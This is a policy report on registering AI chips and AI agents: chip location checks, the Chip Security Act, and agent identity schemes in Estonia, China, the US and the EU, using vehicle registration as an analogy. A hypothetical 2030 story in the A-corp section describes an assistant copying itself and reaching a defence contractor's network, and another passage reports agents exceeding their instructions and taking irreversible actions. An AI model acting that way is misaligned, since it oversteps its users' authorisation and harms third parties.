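Researchers who work on international agreements have mostly kept the idea of a register and expanded what it covers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible treaty under which countries would report the location and identifier of each advanced chip and each chipmaking machine. Without the list of machines, a country could build a secret factory and use it to make unreported chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such "ghost chips" unlikely because advanced chips are so hard to manufacture, but it does not settle how to attach a physical identifier cheaply without harming the chip.

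*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible, and possible in less than a year. It also suggests registering data centres that don't yet have AI chips, perhaps those that use more than a megawatt, enough power for roughly 1,000 H100s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes unique identifiers and a register the first phase of an agreement on secure chips. Random audits and built-in security features would follow. That order seems sensible, since auditors need a list to tell which chips are missing. But the register has little value if nobody audits it, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that it could become "symbolic rather than operational".

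Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper way to audit a register. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. BIS could lend a replacement while staff checked each chip and returned it.

This would interrupt the data centre's work less than it might seem, because technicians already remove faulty chips. In a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, they replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 GPUs a year because of faults. However, embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake. The plan also can't work until BIS has a register to draw the numbers from.

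### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip's manufacturer or a regulator can also check its location over the internet, using a method that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip sends back a signed answer, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

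Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres and still rules out Hong Kong.

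A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Hong Kong, or in Singapore on a poor connection. Landmark servers therefore need to be close to the data centres they check, so that honest owners can answer fast enough. Answers to several servers narrow the area further.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used the speed-of-light limit to test one true and 11 false locations for a chip around the world. The measurements were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, so an owner could still have claimed either of the other two. Of the 169 measuring points that answered, one reported an impossibly short delay because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

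Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. That would fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one that relies only on the speed of light. Smugglers could defeat both systems by taking over a landmark server, or by extracting a chip's key and using it on a machine near the server. Inspectors also can't use the method to locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips can't respond until somebody installs and connects them.

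Avellar and Grunewald rate the main ways to check where chips are. The ratings are their own judgments and not results from trials.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
| Inspection in person | High | It takes many staff, and owners may stage false equipment |
| Inspection by video | Medium | Staff can mislead the camera, or AI can generate the picture |
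| Returning chosen chips at short notice | High | BIS has no register or trained embassy staff for it |
| Signal delay | High | It works only once the chip is running |

They recommend using signal delay continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Even an exact location may not show whether a chip is there legally. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). An H200 in Shanghai could therefore be licensed or smuggled, and an inspector would need to match its serial number to a licence to find out.

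### What American law requires so far

The United States has no general register of AI chips, and Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing one in September 2026. Exporters file details of their shipments, from which BIS can learn what left the country but not what is in a particular data centre today. However, BIS requires data centres abroad that it has approved in advance under its "validated end user" scheme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

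The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose signal delay, inspections, written statements from companies or another method. The requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

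Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text mentions "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, as the defendants in the New York case allegedly did. The wording allows the department to choose random dates but doesn't require it to.

Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Legislators want to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the plan, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last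 legislator whose approval the plan needed.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes an optional software update, built by Nvidia, that could show which country a chip is in. The same month, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Honest owners might find such software useful for managing equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

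### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so there is reason for some caution about his account, but Avellar and Grunewald note that researchers have already built a rudimentary version of the required technology for the H100.

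The cost looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is about a fortieth of the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025. But the estimates don't include the cost of investigators to follow up suspicious answers, and BIS is already short of money and working with outdated technology.

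Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location features would give attackers new ways into chips and the systems that depend on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This addresses the fear that the US government could turn off a customer's chips, but any new firmware can still contain bugs. However, a program that only signs challenges gives an attacker less to work with than one that can shut down a chip.

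Foster's other plans give critics more reason to worry. Reuters reported that he earlier proposed rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A customer who accepts a location check might still fear that it will lead to remote control of the chip.

Privacy matters less for data-centre chips than for cars, because companies own most of the chips and a signal-delay check reveals only a chip's rough location. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* still treats privacy as a question to settle before anyone builds a register, and suggests that a register cover only certain chips or large quantities of chips. Shavit's proposal would leave out gaming computers and could exempt the few individuals who buy data-centre chips.

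Foreign buyers may also dislike American tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make American technology look controlled by Washington, even though companies have good commercial reasons to track chips voluntarily. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group that includes Nvidia, says the three bills could harm American competitiveness. China's government has called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

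Tracking could also make more trade possible. Shavit suggests that the United States might be able to relax some of its bans if it and China agreed on acceptable uses for restricted chips and could verify that the chips were used only in those ways. But a record of a chip's owner and location doesn't show how it is used.

### From a chip to a model

Suppose the purchasing agent's helper, which ordered 4,000 chairs instead of 40, runs on a model too large for one chip, so the cloud company has spread the model's weights over eight. Those eight chips were probably answering many other customers at the same moment, and the helper's next request may have gone to eight different chips in another building. Even if the supplier had the serial number of every chip involved, it could trace the order only to the cloud company.

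Tracing a model to the chips it runs on is no easier. If a developer finds a fault in a model, the chip register can't show which chips are running it, and those chips may change from hour to hour as the cloud company loads different models. Chip numbers would therefore be a poor way to recall a faulty model.

Shavit's saved hashes are meant to connect the two records for training. A chip holds only part of a large model, so its hash doesn't reveal the whole model. The owner would have to keep a full account of each training run, including the data and settings, and show that repeating part of the run produces weights that match the hash. Inspectors could check this on computers that both sides trust, without seeing the owner's secrets.

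In 2023 nobody had a secure and efficient method for checking such an account, and Shavit left finding one to future research. Accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish it from training, so some chips would have to stay outside the system.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between checking that owners have truthfully described how they use their chips and checking that they have no hidden data centres. A register helps mainly with hidden data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors continuously monitor declared sites to check how the chips are used. If the inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

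None of these checks would show that a model is safe. As Shavit notes, training a model for a good purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data. Somebody could also copy the trained weights from a registered data centre and run them on gaming GPUs, which Shavit's directory would leave out.

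## Registering an AI system to someone responsible for it

The supplier stuck with 4,000 chairs needs the name and address of someone responsible for the AI system more than it needs the system's serial number. Vehicle registration provides both kinds of information for cars, though the name in the register proves less than many drivers think.

### Keeper, owner and driver

The British log book names a car's keeper and warns that it is not proof of ownership. Full Fact's *Registering as a car's keeper doesn't automatically mean you don't own it* explains that the keeper is the person who actually uses the car. If a mother buys a car for her son, he can be the keeper while she owns it, and she would prove her ownership with a receipt. The keeper usually has to deal with penalties such as parking tickets.

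American states issue both a title and a registration for a car. The title shows who owns the car and whether a lender has a claim on it. The registration allows the car on the road and needs regular renewal. The title of a leased car is normally in the leasing company's name, while the customer may be the one who registers the car.

Neither country's register shows who was driving. If a speed camera photographs a speeding car, the police can trace the keeper from the number plate, but the keeper may have lent the car to someone else. Section 172 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the keeper to tell the police who was driving. Anyone else must also give information that could help identify the driver, if the police ask for it.

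The keeper has 28 days to answer a notice sent by post. Ignoring it is an offence that carries a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points on the keeper's licence. An ordinary speeding ticket carries three points, so a keeper who was speeding gains little by staying silent.

A keeper has a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that not keeping one was reasonable, so any firm with shared cars has a good reason to keep a log.

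In 2007, the European Court of Human Rights rejected two motorists' argument that section 172 violated their right to silence. The court reasoned that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities, and that the police may ask only a narrow question.

Section 172 assumes that somebody was driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, makes an authorised company, such as the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how a self-driving car drives in Britain. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences committed while the system is in control. The car still has a keeper, who may have to insure and maintain it.

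### Who should be the keeper of an AI system?

Suppose a small shop sells washing machines online. A software company runs sales agents for 300 such shops, using a model that a large developer trained. A customer asks the shop's agent whether a £600 machine can be returned, and the agent says yes, within 60 days, but the shop's limit is 30 days. The customer tries to return the machine on day 45, and the shop refuses.

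The developer is the easiest party to find, since few firms train leading models. If the model tends to invent returns policies, only the developer can retrain it, and customers of other shops may be getting the same wrong answer. But naming the developer as keeper would be like naming Ford as the keeper of every car it has made. The developer has probably never heard of this shop, does not know its policy and has no reason to refund a washing machine. If the software company downloaded the weights, the developer may not even know that the company uses its model.

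The software company, as the deployer, has the log of the conversation and the agent's instructions, and it can switch the agent off the same evening. It would be the best contact in an emergency, but it did not sell the machine. It is a little like a car-hire firm, which in Britain can pass many fixed penalties on to a customer by producing the hire agreement and the customer's signed acceptance of liability.

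The customer is the user here, so making the user the keeper would hold the injured party responsible for the injury. This option makes more sense for a personal agent. If the customer had sent their own agent to haggle over the price, the customer would be its principal and the obvious one to answer for what it agreed.

That leaves the shop, which put the agent in front of the public, set the returns policy, took the money and can honour the promise. A Canadian tribunal reached much the same conclusion in 2024 in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, contrary to company policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

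The shop may not be the only party to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Air Canada case alongside *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Registering the shop as keeper should not release the other firms from liability, just as naming a keeper in the DVLA register does not excuse a careless driver or a carmaker that fitted bad brakes.

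A version of section 172 would make the shop's entry more useful. After a complaint, the shop would have a fixed time to state who runs its agent, and the software company would then have to state which model and instructions produced the answer. The stricter rule for companies would also suit AI agents, because software can easily log its own activity and a shop could rarely argue that keeping no record was reasonable.

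However, a car has one driver at a time, while several firms may have contributed to a false answer. The shop may have left an old policy on its website, the software company may have written poor instructions, or the model may have failed to follow good ones. An investigator would learn where to look from a reply to the notice, but might not learn who was at fault.

### Four government schemes

None of the four main government schemes would clearly lead the washing machine's buyer to the shop. They register different things, and "registry" sometimes means a list of approved companies.

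| Scheme | What gets an entry or number | Record it creates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | The software side of one person | Identifier and registration | The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November; parliament must still pass it |
| China's interconnection standard | An agent | Identifier | Published on 26 June |
| The US AI AGENT Act | A company that provides agents | Registration, which doubles as permission to use large platforms | A Senate bill since July |
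| The EU database | A high-risk system and its provider | Registration | Rules for these systems put off until December 2027 under a deal of May 2026 |

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards giving agents an official number. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes" that would let AI act for people, companies and organisations within set limits. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), a user could, for example, allow an agent only to view data, or to draw up payments up to a certain amount. At present, users may have to give an assistant access to everything to get its help.

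The plan builds on the personal code that every Estonian resident already has. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that government registers, banks and pharmacies all use the same 11 digits to refer to a person. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices, but a thief who learns it can do nothing without the PINs and the owner's ID card or phone.

Estonians also use these codes to give each other limited powers. An accountant files a client's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights that the client has granted. Each grant, called a mandate, links two codes and records what the recipient may do and until when. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Software has no code of its own, so a mandate can't name it as the recipient. When an agent does the accountant's job, the tax office's computers identify only the client.

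Under the design Ilves described in August, a person could request a second code in the same format, probably beginning with 9 so anyone could tell it from a human's. A separate register would tie the code to its owner. If Mari, an invented taxpayer, wanted help with her return, she could give her 9-code a mandate, valid until 30 April, to prepare the return but not submit it. Any program she trusted could then use the code, and the tax office would know that it was dealing with software, whose software it was and what Mari had allowed.

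The code therefore does not identify an individual agent. Ilves calls it a digital twin of the person, and cites Taavi Kotka's argument that someone may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day but needs only one digital identity for all of them. Using one identity avoids having to decide what counts as one agent. But if one of Mari's programs made a mistake, the code alone would not show which one.

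By October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and that the government will see how this works before going further. If the code still works as Ilves described, Mari would be limited to one code, but not to one program. Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, has said that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, without giving agents identities of their own.

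The IT company Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body in favour.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, made the most specific objection, which was that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said an agent would need strong authentication and a way of signing comparable to an Estonian ID card, and that users could lower the security of the whole system by giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection. The objection is a good one, because an agent code without a private key is as easy to copy as a number plate, and mandates make a stolen key more valuable.

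The government approved the bill anyway on 12 November, and it would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the bill is meant to make clear whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt.

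Vahtras pointed to the danger of giving an agent credit card details so that it can buy a flight. A code in an Estonian register would reduce that danger only if the airline checked the register and accepted a limited mandate in place of the card. A foreign airline has little reason to do either for a small country's customers. Public services are a more promising place to start because the government can change both the register and the services that would check it.

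Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on the public services' side of the exchange. Its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project, which has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028, will work out how an office can check whom an agent represents. The project treats permission to read information, to take an action and to give a signature as separate. It also plans to test a complete service process, which should provide better evidence than exists now on whether the code is useful.

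### China, the United States and the European Union

China published its standard on how agents connect to one another nine days after Michal's announcement. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and that the market regulator wants a single system for managing the identities of all agents. State television presented the standard as a way for businesses to plug in standardized components and bring products to market sooner.

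As Cao describes it, the standard mainly creates an identifier. Of the four schemes, only its stated scope would cover the washing machine shop's agent, but a number does not help a customer unless somebody also records who is responsible for the agent. The VIN became useful for recalls because registers already linked cars to people. China could add such a record later.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft bill on 29 June and introduced it on 21 July (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It is now Senate bill 5051, the AI AGENT Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

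The bill is at least as much about competition as about safety. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to let in agents that users choose, even those made by rivals, on fair terms. In return, an agent's provider would have to protect the user's data, keep a real-time record of the agent's actions and avoid steering the user's business for its own benefit.

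The Office of Senator Mark Warner's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "registry of trusted, secure AI agents". The legal text, in the office's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), only requires the provider, rather than each agent, to register before its agents use a platform's interface, so a company with a million agents could have one entry. According to CyberScoop, the provider must also link each agent to the identity of its human operator. This is like DVLA keeping a list of hire companies while each company keeps its own list of customers. The government would have less to manage, but an investigator would depend on the provider's records, which may disappear if the provider goes bankrupt.

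Registration would not prove that an agent is trustworthy. According to Biometric Update, independent bodies could certify providers, and a certified provider would be presumed to meet its main duties unless an opponent showed otherwise. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules from the register, and platforms could turn away providers that are not registered or that keep acting after a user has withdrawn consent. However, CyberScoop notes that the FTC could not stop a platform from dealing with a provider that failed to meet the standards. Excluding such providers would therefore be up to the platforms, which would probably do so because they often have a commercial interest in keeping other companies' agents out.

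The European Union's register, part of the AI Act of 2024, covers systems the act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. The entry lists contact details, the system's trade name, a reference for tracing it, its purpose, and whether it is still on sale or has been recalled.

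A public authority that uses such a system must also register and link its entry to the provider's, but a private company generally doesn't have to. If a city council and a bank used the same scoring system, the public could find out from the database that the council used it, but not that the bank did. For private users, the database is closer to a catalogue of car models than to a register of keepers.

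Under these rules, a provider whose system falls within a listed use can decide that it is not high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task, but must still register it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that requirement, which would have left the public with no easy way to see which companies had exempted themselves. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the requirement, but to postpone the rules for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

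Using an AI agent to sell washing machines is not on the list of high-risk uses, so neither the shop nor the software company would appear in the database, even after 2027.

### Tying each agent to a registered person

Legal scholars have proposed more general registers. The most cautious designs keep existing legal categories and make sure every agent has a person or company responsible for it.

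Blycha and colleagues point out that, under current protocols, a signature can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the access had the authority to do so. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each AI system as a legal object attached to one or more identified legal persons (people or companies).

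It would also attach machine-readable rules to the system and check each act against them as it happens. The shop's rules might include the 30-day limit on returns, so the check could block a message from the agent offering 60 days and record the attempt. A numerical limit is easy to check this way, but deciding whether a sales pitch is misleading takes judgment, and a program that does so may make the same sort of mistake as the agent.

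The design would make it hard for a keeper to claim that they could not have foreseen what a system did. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents' unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, because companies have already published accounts of agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A director who deploys an agent should therefore limit its authority and be able to revoke it.

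They also report that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without directors knowing. This is a practical problem for any register, because a company cannot register an agent it doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues reply that directors ought to know what goes on in their companies. That duty may decide who pays after an accident, but it won't get the agent registered beforehand.

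Registration could also help with the cost of liability. Some lawyers would hold an agent's deployer strictly liable, meaning even if the deployer had taken every reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that without a reliable record of which agent did what, firms could not manage or insure against this risk and might give up on agents altogether. They have not yet tested the architecture empirically, and list that among the open questions.

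### Registration modelled on company law

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a three-tier system that would offer companies a benefit in exchange for registering AI agents. Founders register a company partly for a similar reason, since the law then limits their losses to what they put in.

| Tier | What the registrant does | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier for the agent | The agent becomes visible to the legal system |
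| Standard | Registers the agent with a defined set of attributes | A new legal status, with protections such as limited liability |
| Full | Posts a bond and accepts a contract for settling disputes | Money and a procedure are ready if something goes wrong |

Only the first tier is purely an identifier, like a VIN. The second is a registration that changes the agent's legal position, as a certificate of incorporation does for a business. The third is closer to compulsory car insurance. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, would hold the bond, and the contract would be readable by both people and software.

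Werbach argues that liability law can't work for AI agents until someone can identify the responsible party, trace the cause of the harm, establish what authority the agent had and find money to pay the victim. The tiers would supply this information step by step, and insurers could then use it to price policies. Cheaper insurance would give more companies a reason to register, so the scheme could grow without a government mandate.

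Limiting liability to encourage registration could leave victims worse off. Suppose the shop's agent misleads 40 customers, each of whom loses £300, for a total of £12,000. Under the reasoning of the Air Canada case, the shop owes all of it. If the shop had registered its agent in the full tier with a £10,000 bond, and the law limited its liability to that amount, the customers would be £2,000 short, even though the agent would be easier to trace.

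Werbach's safeguard is "piercing the veil", a doctrine that lets a court hold a company's owners personally liable if they have abused the company's separate status. But customers with £50 each at stake will seldom go to court. Setting the bond according to the harm an agent could do would protect them better, though someone would first have to estimate that harm and update the estimate when the agent's job changed.

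A voluntary scheme also attracts careful firms with good agents, which have the most to gain from cheaper insurance, but not fraudsters, who would rather stay out. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough for their own proposal and look to legal mandates instead. A blockchain doesn't help with this, since it preserves whatever people enter, true or false.

### The algorithmic corporation

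Arbel and colleagues propose what they call an A-corp, which goes further than a register of agents. An A-corp is a company that can own property, make contracts and be sued. AIs would run it, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

A story set in 2030 illustrates how hard it can be to find who is responsible for an AI system. An AI assistant offers to speed up a user's slow home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to study the neighbourhood's networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

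An A-corp would use a digital certificate to mark the actions it is responsible for. If the washing machine shop set up an A-corp, it would work roughly like this.

1. The shop's owner registers an A-corp under the owner's name and gives it some money and computing power.
2. The owner gives the certificate to an AI that acts as manager.
3. The manager grants limited powers to other agents. One may answer questions about returns, for example, and another may approve refunds of up to £50.
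4. Whenever an agent makes a binding promise, it presents proof that its authority comes from the certificate.
5. If the promise is false, the customer claims against the A-corp, and a court can trace it to the owner.

This ties every certified action to a human, which is the "thin" identity that Arbel and colleagues want. They expect financial incentives to produce "thick" identity, the grouping of AIs by shared goals. Every AI needs computing power to pursue its goals, and an agent whose goals differ from its manager's may waste or steal the company's resources if the manager gives it broad powers. Managers would therefore vet and audit the agents they use. Companies whose managers did this badly would lose lawsuits, run out of money and close. In the long run, each remaining company should behave like a single agent that avoids breaking the law because penalties would reduce its resources.

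The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly to criminals. One worry is that such companies would register in whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could require A-corp status for access to the American market and to computing power, which even a company registered abroad would need. This answer is more convincing for large operations than for small ones, since a criminal can run a small open-source agent on an ordinary computer.

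Identifying the owners may be harder than the proposal suggests. Arbel and colleagues cite an American law that requires companies to report the people who ultimately own them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. If a shell company owned an A-corp, the register would list an owner, but there might be no reachable person behind it. Lawmakers would have to restore something like the old requirement, at least for A-corps.

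The proposal also has difficulty with actions that nobody signs. Under it, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if the A-corp's certificate is attached. This works for contracts and payments because the other side can refuse to deal without a certificate. The customer's software, for example, could warn that a promise of 60 days carried no certificate. But the agents in the story connected to a contractor's network without asking anyone to accept a signature, and an agent that breaks into a computer will not present one. For such harms, investigators would still need logs or records of who paid for the computing power.

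The argument also relies on bad A-corps failing in the long run, and they could do a lot of damage first. An A-corp with £500 in its account has little to lose from a lawsuit over £12,000. If an agent's goal is to finish a task this afternoon, the risk of its company failing later may not deter it.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as critics, argue that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain agents' behaviour a good deal, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents. They seem right about the washing machine shop, an existing business that a customer can sue. Putting an A-corp between the shop and the customer would add a company without adding any money. A-corps would be more useful if agents ran businesses for months with little supervision, which the stronger systems of late 2026 are beginning to make plausible.

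Argentina may be the first to test a related idea. According to CPO Magazine, it is drafting laws to register businesses made up of AI agents as "non-human corporations". Individual agents would not need their own digital IDs, so the register would cover the company and leave the company to count its agents.

### Registering the principal instead

A simpler option is to leave agents out of the public register and identify the organisations they act for. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, already identifies companies and other organisations. Financial regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis, when banks and officials had struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. Anyone can look up an LEI for free and find the organisation's legal name, address and, in many cases, parent company.

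GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, also has a version that software can check, the verifiable LEI. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on a GLEIF paper that proposes it as a basis for payments by agents. It uses a chain of signatures, as a website's certificate does. GLEIF vouches for an issuer, the issuer vouches for a company, and the company can sign a statement about its agent, such as "may buy office supplies for up to £1,000 until Friday". A supplier that receives an order can check each signature in turn.

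GLEIF has an interest in finding new uses for its codes, but the case for registering principals doesn't depend on GLEIF's claims. The purchasing firm could start another thousand helpers without any change to the public register. The firm also has assets, an address and a duty to answer a court, which an agent doesn't.

The drawback is that an LEI doesn't identify the agent, just as a keeper's name doesn't identify a car. The supplier of the chairs would know which firm to bill but not which agent to block, unless the firm added its own instance number to each order, which would serve the purpose of a VIN.

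Private individuals generally can't get an LEI for their personal affairs, so the traveller who sends an agent to book a hotel would need another identifier. Estonia's personal code would work for its own residents, and the two approaches fit together well there because companies already have registry codes that work in the same mandates as personal codes. Most countries have no personal number that banks, shops and public offices all accept, and people in some of them would strongly object to one.

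Organisation codes also go out of date. A company has to renew its LEI every year, and one that doesn't may leave an old address in the database, much as a car's keeper may move house without telling DVLA. A valid code doesn't prove that a company is honest or solvent, because a shell company can get one.

For the buyer of the washing machine, the LEI may still be enough to start with. If the agent's chat window displayed the shop's LEI and a reference number for the conversation, the buyer could look up the shop's legal name and address and send it a claim for £600. The shop could then use the reference number to get the log from the software company and find out whether the promise of 60 days came from an old policy page or from the model.

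## Permission to operate

With a company code, the buyer of the washing machine would know which company to claim against, but not whether anyone had tested the shop's agent or whether the shop had allowed it to promise refunds. For cars, several separate permissions cover such questions, and a car can lose one while keeping the rest.

### Four permissions for one car

A British driver on the way to the supermarket depends on four permissions, which cover different things and end in different ways.

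| Permission | What it covers | What somebody checks | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A design | Safety, security and environmental rules | No fixed term, though new rules can end it for cars not yet sold | The approval authority |
| MOT | One car | Brakes, tyres, lights, emissions and other parts that wear | A year | Police and official examiners can ban an unsafe car from the road at any time |
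| Driving licence | One person | Knowledge of the rules, driving skill, eyesight and health | Usually until age 70, with a new photocard every ten years | A court, or DVLA on medical grounds |
| Insurance | Particular drivers and uses | The risk, which the insurer prices | Usually a year | The insurer or the policyholder |

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that type approval certifies a design before anyone sells or registers cars built to it. Crash tests destroy the car, so the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) relies on tests of a few examples, and the manufacturer must build the rest to match. Small manufacturers have a separate route, capped at 250 or 500 vehicles depending on the category. Someone who imports or assembles a single car can apply for approval of just that car.

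The MOT is a later check of a car's condition, which becomes compulsory when the car is three years old, according to *Structurally modified vehicles*. A pass applies only to the car's condition on the day of the test, and the test doesn't cover the engine, clutch or gearbox.

A court can ban a driver without knowing anything about the car, and a mechanic can fail the car without knowing who drives it, so each authority can act on its own evidence.

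### How far each one carries over to AI

Type approval has the closest counterpart in AI, the evaluation of a model version before release. It would work better for AI in one respect, because every copy of the weights is identical, while a factory can build a bad car from a good design. But the shop's agent can issue refunds and the model alone can't, so testing only the model, like approving only a car's engine, misses some of the harm the agent could do.

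The MOT's yearly schedule makes little sense for a deployed AI system, because model weights don't wear out as brakes do. The system still changes when deployers edit its instructions or connect new tools, and as its memory fills up. Attackers also find new methods. Tests after each significant change, with random checks in between, would suit it better than a yearly test.

It is harder to find an AI equivalent of the driving licence. A driving test examines a person because drivers take their skill from one car to the next. An agent's skill is mostly in the model, which the evaluation already covers, so a licence for a developer or deployer would have to test whether the organisation watches its systems, can respond at night and can pay for damage. British bus and haulage companies already need licences of this kind. The Department for Transport describes "good repute" as a well-established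 test in those industries, which a company fails if, for example, it has unspent convictions for serious offences.

Insurance carries over well from cars to AI systems as a way to make sure victims get paid, but AI risks are harder to pool. Car crashes mostly happen independently, so premiums from many drivers cover the few who crash each day. One bad update could make the agents of all 300 shops in the washing machine example give the same wrong answer in a single afternoon. An insurer would have to hold enough money to pay all those claims at once or cap what it pays.

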